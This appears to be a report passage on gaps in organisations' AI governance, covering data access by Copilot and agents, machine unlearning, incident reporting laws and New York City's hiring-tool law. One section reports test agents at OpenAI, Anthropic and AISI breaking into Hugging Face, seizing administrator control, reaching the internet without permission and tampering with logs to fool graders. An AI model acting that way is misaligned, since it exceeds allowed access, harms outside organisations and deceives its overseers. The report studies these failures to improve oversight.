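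In early 2026 Copilot failed in a different way when a coding error let it summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, although their employers had set policies to block this. Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January and has since fixed it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) refers to privacy breaches, which seems too strong for emails in the user's own folders. The episode matters more for record-keeping, because a company that had documented its labelled emails as off limits to Copilot had, through no fault of its own, a false record until the fix arrived.

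Companies can also mistake hiding files for restricting them. Heil (2026), in *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents*, describes a test of a Microsoft setting that keeps a site's contents out of search results and Copilot. Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov applied it to a site with two documents, then looked for a distinctive keyword from an account with full access. The ordinary search found nothing, but an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, found the file because the setting had not changed who could open it. The test was tiny, but one success is enough to show that administrators can't rely on the setting to block access.

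Passwords make it even harder to list what data an AI system can reach. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant, unable to find a configuration file during a routine review, collected all of the computer's stored settings and leaked working passwords. Anyone who has such a password can open whatever it protects, and a list of the files the assistant was meant to read would not include any of that.

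Many organisations seem to deploy AI tools without checking permissions first. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers a survey by the software company Syskit, in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by CoreView, in which two thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Both companies sell tools for managing Microsoft 365, which is some reason to doubt the exact figures. Still, the delays suggest that many security leaders are aware that they don't know what data Copilot would find.

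Asking the users would not help much. In *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025), some participants trusted that their employer had put the right controls in place, but many were unsure what data Copilot could access or how to restrict it.

### Access beyond what the task needs

Least privilege is a long-standing rule in security engineering that a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. Organisations rarely achieve this even for ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the coding site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, but agents work through the same kinds of account and may try permissions that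 a person never noticed.

Agents don't reliably choose the tool with less access either. In another study the paper cites, 6 of 11 language-model agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when one with less access would have been enough.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. One skill for tracking and charting a user's hours of concentrated work also included instructions for the agent to collect network settings and the history of typed commands and send them out. The researchers tested whether such actions were necessary by removing them and running the task again. They counted an action as unnecessary if the user still got what they had asked for without it. They also flagged actions that went beyond what the request allowed.

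The researchers found excessive behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about 10%. Their software performed well on 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, but half of those were over-privileged, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the 6,590 than they did in that test. The count includes skills that overreach by running commands or changing settings, as well as by reading data.

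An administrator may be unable to see all of a Microsoft 365 application's permissions until after installing it, because the main marketplace does not publish the full list. Longo and colleagues collected more than 8,000 of these applications but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069, partly because some applications ask for no permissions and the researchers' automated installer often failed. Many of the applications they could examine asked for access to the whole organisation's data, some without a clear need for it.

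Permissions also tend to grow. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how users click "Always Allow" without reading what they are granting. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, adds that tools request more access when they gain features and keep it when developers remove those features. A permission review therefore becomes less accurate over time.

### Where data goes after use

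In 2021, engineers in Facebook's advertising division wrote an internal document about the company's difficulty controlling its use of personal data. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022) published its contents in *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*. The engineers wrote that they had built systems with "open borders", and compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests* quotes their conclusion that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how their systems used data. As a result, the company could not confidently promise not to use certain data for a certain purpose.

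A company must be able to make that promise for its GDPR records to be reliable, because those records state the purpose of each use of data. The document is strong evidence in one respect, because the engineers were writing for colleagues, not the public, though they may have stressed the problem to win resources to fix it. It is also five years old and concerns an unusually large company. Yet Facebook had more money and engineering talent than almost any other organisation, which suggests that neither is enough once data has spread through thousands of connected systems. Banks also still struggle with data lineage, the tracing of data from its origin to its final use, according to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026).

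During 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations handle requests to erase personal data, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Seventeen authorities found organisations whose procedures for these requests were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. A few reported that organisations could not identify all the data a request covered because they had no structured map of it. Some organisations did not consult their own records of processing, and one believed that emails were outside the scope of requests by default.

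Half the authorities raised concerns about back-ups, which many organisations excluded from erasure without giving a reason. Other organisations "anonymised" data instead of deleting it but only masked part of it, so the person might still be identifiable.

Almost two thirds of the authorities nevertheless rated compliance as average, and a few rated it high. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so many had never had to find out whether their procedures worked. Compliance may be worse than the answers suggest. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, and one likely reason some did not reply is that they had no procedure to describe.

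The questionnaire was about data protection in general, and AI adds more places to search. If an employee asks the personnel assistant to summarise a customer's complaint and saves the answer in a shared folder, the customer's data exists in the original record, the chat history, the logs and the new file, and deleting the original record doesn't remove the other copies. If the whole company can open the folder, the assistant can also show the summary to employees who can't open the original record.

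### Erasing data from a trained model

An administrator who can find a file can delete it, but training a model on that file leaves no separate record in the weights to delete. Each training example slightly changes a very large number of weights, which also carry what the model learned from everything else. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) names Article 17 of the GDPR as one reason researchers are looking for ways to remove data from models. Whether Article 17 covers a model's weights depends on the case, and in particular on whether somebody could extract a person's data from them.

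The only exact way to remove the influence of data from a trained model is to train the model again without it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the gold standard but considers it far too expensive for large language models. Researchers have therefore developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

One common method runs training in reverse. Ordinary training measures how badly the model predicts a text, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Unlearning raises the loss on the data to be forgotten and lowers it on other data so that the model keeps its abilities:

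new weights = old weights + η × (slope of loss on forgotten data) − η × λ × (slope of loss on kept data)

The slope is how much the loss changes with each weight, η sets the size of the step, and λ sets how strongly to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. If λ is too small, the model loses abilities the company wants to keep. If it is too large, traces of the data may remain. The two kinds of data also overlap, because a model that learned about a person from a CV also learned about CVs in general from it.

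It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. The TOFU benchmark addresses this by training a model on facts about fictional authors, applying an unlearning method, and comparing the result with a model that never saw those facts. A company handling a real erasure request normally has no such model for comparison, since making one would require the retraining it was trying to avoid.

The results of unlearning so far are mixed. *Unlearning What Matters* describes an attempt to remove the Harry Potter books from a language model, but later analysis found traces of them. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness, and that guaranteeing forgetting is still an open problem. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that published scores are hard to compare because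 researchers have often tested their methods on different models and data. It also separates ordinary tests from deliberate attempts to recover the information, since a model that passes the ordinary tests may still reveal the information when someone tries to extract it.

A company that receives an erasure request today can often make its model less likely to repeat a person's data, but it usually can't prove that the data is gone. Keeping personal data out of training is much easier than removing it later. If an assistant instead looks up customer records in a database, deleting a record removes it from all later searches.

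### Limiting reach without a complete map

This suggests that an organisation need not map all the data a system could read if it strictly limits what the system can open. In the earlier example, the company could copy the 2,000 policy files into a separate store, give the assistant an account that opens only that store, and disconnect the customer-service tool. The assistant could then reach only those files, however many forgotten links existed elsewhere. Someone would still have to check the 2,000 files, but that is a manageable job.

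*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) takes the idea further by setting permissions separately for each task. Companies give human employees permissions by role because nobody could adjust them for each piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out which permissions the task needs. The main advantage is that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential it never receives. The tests showed that the approach is feasible but not yet ready for general use.

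Permissions can also limit what an agent does within a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on which tools are visible to an agent, when it may call them, what it may request, how much data they return, and how much authority it can delegate to another agent. The customer-service tool could return the delivery date for one order number and withhold the rest of the record. But software that derives permissions from a request can grant too much access if the request is ambiguous or an attacker has manipulated it.

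Some evidence suggests that agents can remain useful under tighter limits. When Wu and colleagues restricted the excessive actions they had found in skills, the number of such actions fell by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks in the test.

But someone competent has to set the limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. The policies they wrote blocked less overreach than an automatic mode or approving each action individually, though they caused fewer interruptions than individual approval. A small firm without an experienced administrator may therefore get less protection from narrow permissions than the technical results suggest.

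Restricting an AI assistant's account is a convincing way to control what it reads while running, and a company that can't map its data should probably start there. But this does much less to meet the company's other duties. It doesn't show what the model learned in training or recall copies the assistant has already made. When a former job applicant asks the company to erase their data, it also has to search the files that the assistant can no longer open.

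## Noticing, recognising and reporting AI incidents

Incident detection is the ability to notice harm or a near miss and recognise that an AI system caused it. An organisation can lack this ability even if it knows which AI systems it runs, which models they use and what data they can reach.

An incident report takes six steps. The system leaves a record of what it did. Somebody notices a harm, links it to the AI system and judges that the law requires a report. They pass the facts to the organisation that has to report, and that organisation informs the authority. If one step fails, the later ones usually don't happen unless an outsider, such as a journalist, intervenes.

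### From harm to report

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with an AI system bought from a provider. After the provider updates the system, it starts to reject women more often than men with the same finances.

To reconstruct what happened, the bank needs a log of the inputs, score and system version for every decision. The version is easy to leave out, and without it the bank may see that rejections rose in March but not that the system changed that month.

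As in the hiring example, the harm is visible only across many decisions. Suppose the bank used to reject 30% of both sexes and now rejects 36% of women. To have a four-in-five chance of telling this difference from luck, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly this many applicants of each sex:

7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.06² ≈ 960

The 7.84 comes from the two error rates, the term in brackets measures how much rejections vary by chance, and 0.06 is the gap to detect. A bank with 20 applications a day, half of them from women, would need 96 days to detect that gap. A provider that could pool the results of 50 such banks would need about two days. The bank may never be able to make the comparison for ethnic origin, because data protection law restricts collecting that information.

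The bank still has to link the gap to the system, since a new lending policy or a change in who applies could also explain it. The cleanest test is to run the old and new versions of the system on the same applications, which is possible only if somebody kept the old version and the inputs. If a loan officer signs off on every decision, managers may blame the officer for a mistake that began with the system's score.

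The bank must then decide whether this is a "serious incident". Sex discrimination would probably qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, like the age discrimination in the hiring example. The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property or the environment, but not near misses. Recognising a breach of rights takes legal judgement, and the analyst who finds the pattern may see only a drop in accuracy.

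Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, found no accepted standard for defining AI incidents or rating their severity, and no standard tools for detecting them automatically. They contrast this with cybersecurity, which has a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In September 2025, almost two months after the AI Act's deadline, the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance that narrows the gap for high-risk systems by clarifying definitions and giving examples. The Commission published a reporting template alongside it.

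The provider has to make the report, so the bank must pass on what it knows. Its complaints team may treat the matter as customer service, and its lawyers may hesitate to tell a supplier that the bank has discriminated. If 50 banks each see a small, odd pattern and none mentions it, the provider has no reason to look. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the draft guidance, deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours. That period begins only after the bank has identified the incident. A deployer that cannot reach the provider has to follow the reporting rules itself.

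Article 73 allows the provider to send an incomplete report and finish it later, so doubt about the cause is no reason to miss the deadline. The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A quick repair can destroy evidence, and in the bank's case a routine update in April could have done so before anyone knew there was evidence to preserve.

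### Deadlines and what starts them

The main reporting laws differ in how long they allow and, more importantly, in what starts the clock.

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Art. 73 | Provider of a high-risk system: serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident |
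| AI Act Art. 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk: serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The article names no starting point |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer: critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident, or discovers the imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer: critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so; for the 24 hours, it discovers the imminent risk |

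The bank's case shows how little of the delay a deadline may control. Suppose the system wrongly rejects an applicant on day 0. She complains on day 40. On day 55 the bank recognises the AI system as the cause and tells the provider the same day. If awareness begins then, the provider has until day 70:

55 + 15 = 70

The 15-day limit applies only to the last 15 of those 70 days. Cutting it to 72 hours would make the latest lawful report due 12 days earlier, while recognising the cause on the day of the complaint would make it due 15 days earlier. A deadline that starts when an organisation becomes aware also puts no pressure on it to look sooner.

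Day 70 is an outer limit. The European Commission's text of Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that confirmed the link on day 58 could not lawfully wait until day 70.

A regulator might also argue that the bank became aware on day 40, when it learned of the harm, which would move the deadline to day 55. The Act's wording favours the later date, because it defines a serious incident as one that an AI system leads to, and on day 40 the bank knew only that a customer was unhappy. But a bank would have a weaker case if it already had evidence that the AI system led to the harm and failed to recognise it.

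New York's law deals with that situation. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The RAISE Act does not apply to banks, but if the same wording did, and the complaint contained enough to implicate the scoring system, the limit would expire on day 43. California's version, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, refers only to "discovering" the incident. The New York wording makes it harder to delay a report despite having evidence, but it doesn't help when nobody has collected the evidence.

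### What 480 public incidents show

Mumtaz and colleagues found that internal monitoring had caught only 5% of 480 AI incidents. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect cases largely from the news. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to the oversight of AI in use, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes.

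Software then searched the reports and the database's labels for signs that organisations had followed nine provisions of the AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR. For 77.1% of the incidents, it found the provider non-compliant with the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after release. Where the duty to report serious incidents seemed to apply, there was no evidence of a report in 82.9% of cases. Some form of recall, suspension or withdrawal followed 57.5% of the incidents, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

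Of the 24 incidents that internal monitoring caught, 21 (87.5%) showed full or partial signs of the monitoring that the AI Act requires, compared with about 24 (5.3%) of the 456 that outsiders revealed. The gap was much smaller on the NIST framework, at 95.8% compared with 58.1%. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of compliance and plausibly contributes to it. They warn that 24 cases is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

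The comparison is also partly circular, which is a more basic problem. The software scored AI Act monitoring using keywords in the reports and how the incident came to light, so an incident that a company caught through its own monitoring already had evidence of monitoring counted towards its score. The study's significance test shows that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't rule out that the scoring method created the gap.

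The study also sometimes treats a lack of evidence for a practice as evidence that the practice was absent. It found signs of monitoring in about 9.4% of incidents and rated 77.1% non-compliant, which leaves 13.5% with too little evidence to judge. A later summary lists continuous monitoring as absent in 90.6%, which counts the undecided cases as failures. Even the 77.1% depends on what reporters chose to write. A journalist covering a chatbot's bad advice rarely asks whether the company has a monitoring plan, so a plan may exist but go unreported.

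These figures do not measure lawbreaking either. All 480 incidents happened before the monitoring and reporting articles formally began to apply in August 2026. The percentages are also based on all 480 incidents, wherever they occurred, whereas the monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems on the EU market.

The database's bias towards failures that outsiders found could also be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that companies catch 1,000 incidents themselves and 2% of these become public, while outsiders catch 500 and 90% become public. The public record would then hold 20 incidents caught by companies and 450 caught by outsiders, so internal monitoring would seem to have caught 4% of incidents when it had caught two thirds. A 5% share in the database is therefore compatible with either good or bad detection inside companies.

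The 5% figure describes a narrower group. When an AI failure becomes public, someone outside the company has usually noticed it first, often someone affected by it. A company that wants to hear about its failures early should therefore make complaining easy for customers and train the staff who read complaints to ask whether AI was involved.

### Reports about medical devices

Medical devices offer a useful comparison because manufacturers in the United States have had to report incidents for decades, giving them time to build the routines that AI laws now assume organisations have. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their devices, and the FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

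Even when people know that a device contains AI, they can struggle to tell whether the AI contributed to a safety problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to the AI, while 148 (34.5%) gave too little information to decide. The share in which AI might have played a part could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. A nurse reporting a faulty scan may not know that the device contains AI at all.

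*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 events from the same database, reported between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% involved actual harm, and another 66% were hazards that could have caused harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of events, so an investigator who tested only the algorithm would have missed most of the causes.

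Mistakes in using the devices made up only 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to involve harm as faults in the devices themselves. Reporting may explain part of that difference. A manufacturer can often detect a malfunction from its own data, but it normally learns of a misreading or a misplaced sensor only if a clinician reports it, and clinicians are more likely to do so when a patient has been hurt. The true number of harmless mistakes is probably much higher than the number reported.

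Neither study can measure how often AI devices harm patients, because MAUDE does not record how many times people use a device without trouble, and nobody knows how many events go unreported.

The European Union will depend heavily on its existing reporting system for medical devices. Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. They report deaths and injuries under the medical device rules instead. This spares manufacturers from reporting the same injury twice, but regulators will learn of AI's role only if those reports record it, and the American evidence suggests that they often don't.

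### How three organisations discovered what their agents had done

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real outside organisations. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

| Who ran the tests | When the agents acted | Who noticed | Time until the tester recognised its own agents | Who was told |
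|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Hugging Face first; OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July | 9 days | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old test records | About three months for the earliest | Affected organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI's general security monitoring | 3 days | GitHub and affected users, then the public |

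OpenAI had warnings well before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response.

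Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The programmer Simon Willison notes that its announcement identified the attacker as an AI agent but said the model was still unknown. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not yet suspect its own agents. Its monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, but nothing linked that alert to Hugging Face. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had collected the same login credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. Neither company could have fully identified the incident from its own records.

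When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the 19 July alert, but the victim had published its own account three days before. Mumtaz and colleagues sorted incidents into "internal" and "external" detection, and this one would be hard to place in either category.

Anthropic had complete records but had not looked at them closely enough. OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents, involving six runs, by the next day. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that supplied the test environment had known that the machines could reach the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached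 by 30 July had not noticed anything either. If OpenAI had kept its own incident quiet, these three might have stayed undiscovered for much longer.

AISI was quickest, though partly by luck. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped every run within about an hour. The team noticed only because general network monitoring happened to pick up one agent's traffic. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions, and it is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. In the most serious case, an outside software maintainer had to spot and reject an agent's malicious code.

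These organisations have some of the world's best AI expertise and kept detailed records of what their agents did. Ordinary deployers have much less of both. However, the delays don't measure how quickly the companies would notice harm from their public products, because those products have safeguards that the tests lacked. OpenAI later ran its production review system on some of the records and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

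### What the law required them to report

California's reporting duty was in force in July 2026, but an official in the governor's emergency services office told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

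SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Three of the four kinds require death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) lists the same four kinds, so the RAISE Act's shorter deadline would not have helped.

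The fourth kind is open to some dispute. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to trick the software grading them, in a test meant to provoke hacking rather than deception. The developer is the first to judge whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the incident would require a report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

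OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before going public, officials said on 31 July (Foo, 2026). It is less certain that they had to. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that this duty begins when a model is placed on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. This argument may not exempt the whole incident, because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

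OpenAI did file a formal EU report on a separate episode, which took place on the wiki in that title. The reporting duty worked in that case only because outside researchers, who had no duty to look, discovered the episode after the existing monitoring had missed it.

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its law. From 1 January 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Since officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify as one, the summary might not mention it.

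## How rules fail when a capacity is missing

California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because of how legislators had defined an incident. A better-worded rule can still fail if the organisation it binds lacks a capacity the rule depends on. This happens in at least five ways. Organisations don't apply the rule to systems missing from their inventory. Their documents describe an approved system that differs from the one in use. They decide for themselves that the rule doesn't apply to them. Duties that begin only when an organisation knows about a problem favour organisations that don't look for problems. Staff who know about a problem may lack the time or authority to fix it.

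### Systems missing from the list

Most duties apply to individual systems, so nobody carries them out for a system that nobody has listed. The IRS, for instance, left ID.me's identity checks out of its inventory, so anyone working through the list would have skipped them. New York City runs a similar risk. According to City & State, it relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary. An agency that overlooks a tool will not request an assessment of it, and the city will have no record that one is missing.

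Unlisted systems also make a company's own figures look better than they should. Suppose a company runs 200 AI systems but has listed only 150. It knows which model each of 120 listed systems uses, has mapped the data that 90 of those 120 can reach, and monitors 45 of those 90.

| Capacity | Systems that pass | Share of the previous row | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 150 | 75% | 75% |
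| Model known | 120 | 80% | 60% |
| Data mapped | 90 | 75% | 45% |
| Monitored | 45 | 50% | 22.5% |

Each step covers at least half of the systems that reach it, so four different managers could each report a tolerable result. But the shares multiply:

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.225

The company can't calculate this figure because it doesn't know about the 50 unlisted systems. It would divide 45 by 150 and report that 30% of its AI systems pass all four tests. If it then searched properly and found them, the reported share would drop to 22.5%, even though the company would know more than before. So a manager whose bonus depends on that percentage has a reason not to search.

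The calculation works only because each step counts systems that passed the previous one. Surveys usually measure each capacity separately, so a company's results can look respectable even when none of its systems is fully under control. For example, if a company had listed 75% of its 200 systems, knew which models 80% used, had mapped the data for 75% and monitored 50%, the number with all four could be anything from 0 to 100, depending on whether the gaps fell on the same systems.

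### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied example of a rule that leaves organisations to decide whether it applies to them. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that use AI or statistical methods to help employers screen applicants or choose staff for promotion.

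Under the official guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool on city residents, it must also tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws. The employer has these duties even though a vendor usually built the tool and holds most of the information about it.

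The audit compares how often people of different sexes and ethnic groups get through. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is the impact ratio:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it but may be breaking discrimination law.

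The city's rules cover a hiring tool's score or ranking only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies buy the same program and one gives its score 40% of the weight and three other criteria 20% each, that company needs an audit. The other company doesn't need one if it gives the score 40% and work experience 60%. To apply this test honestly, an employer has to know how much weight its recruiters actually give the score, and few are likely to record that.

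### Why non-use and non-compliance look the same

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports on a search by 155 students of 391 employers' websites for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

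Wright and colleagues give seven reasons why an employer might show nothing, so it does not follow that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, or may send its notices privately. It may never have heard of the law, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may have put the documents where hardly anyone will find them, or have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Some of these are legal and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody can count a missing audit as a violation without knowing whether the law applied.

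The students found published audits from 14 of the 267 employers, but the number that use a covered tool is unknown. If only those 14 use one, they all published an audit, but if half of the 267 do, only about one in ten complied.

Some employers may not be using AI hiring tools at all. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Each of these firms could have had no such tool, or had one that it considered out of scope. Firms with an uncomfortable answer were also probably less likely to reply.

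In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. But a program that only stores applications is not a covered tool, so the gap between 2% and 98% does not show how many companies broke the law either.

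The city could have avoided much of this uncertainty, but it keeps no public collection of audits and does not require employers without a covered tool to say so. Employers also replace each year's audit with the next at the same web address, which erases the record of earlier compliance. Even with a complete collection, an inspector would have to interview recruiters or watch them work to learn whether a score counted for more than any other factor.

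Public bodies also exempt themselves. Government Technology reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and city agencies, examined AI at four state agencies between 2019 and 2024, including those for motor vehicles, prisons and older people. Only the motor vehicles department had its own policies for overseeing AI. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* says the department exempted its facial recognition system from review, although the state's guidelines clearly count such systems as AI. It also says the Office for the Aging was not sure whether the state policy covered the AI companion device it offers older people. BABL AI sells audits of this kind, but these two findings come from the comptroller.

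### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 during the law's first two years. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

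This shows that two sets of officials can read the same documents and reach very different results. It doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company can account for several potential violations and nobody has fully investigated them.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies reviewed came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them as having published bias audits. Every company in the review had therefore made some effort to comply. The review could not have included an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, so neither the city's count of one violation nor the comptroller's count of 17 covers the employers the law was most likely to miss.

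Complaints were supposed to reveal those employers, but the department received few. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had not checked whether its intake system was capturing complaints under this law.

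A better helpline would solve only part of this. The department's guidance says a complaint should include the name and type of the tool and any notice the applicant received. An applicant who received no notice will rarely know the tool's name, or even that the employer used one. An employer that breaks its duty to notify applicants therefore also withholds the information they need to complain about the breach.

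The comptroller concluded that the law allowed the department to investigate without a complaint, but that it rarely did so. Wright and colleagues argue that the law gave it no such power. The comptroller's reading is more convincing, since the department had examined 32 companies on its own initiative.

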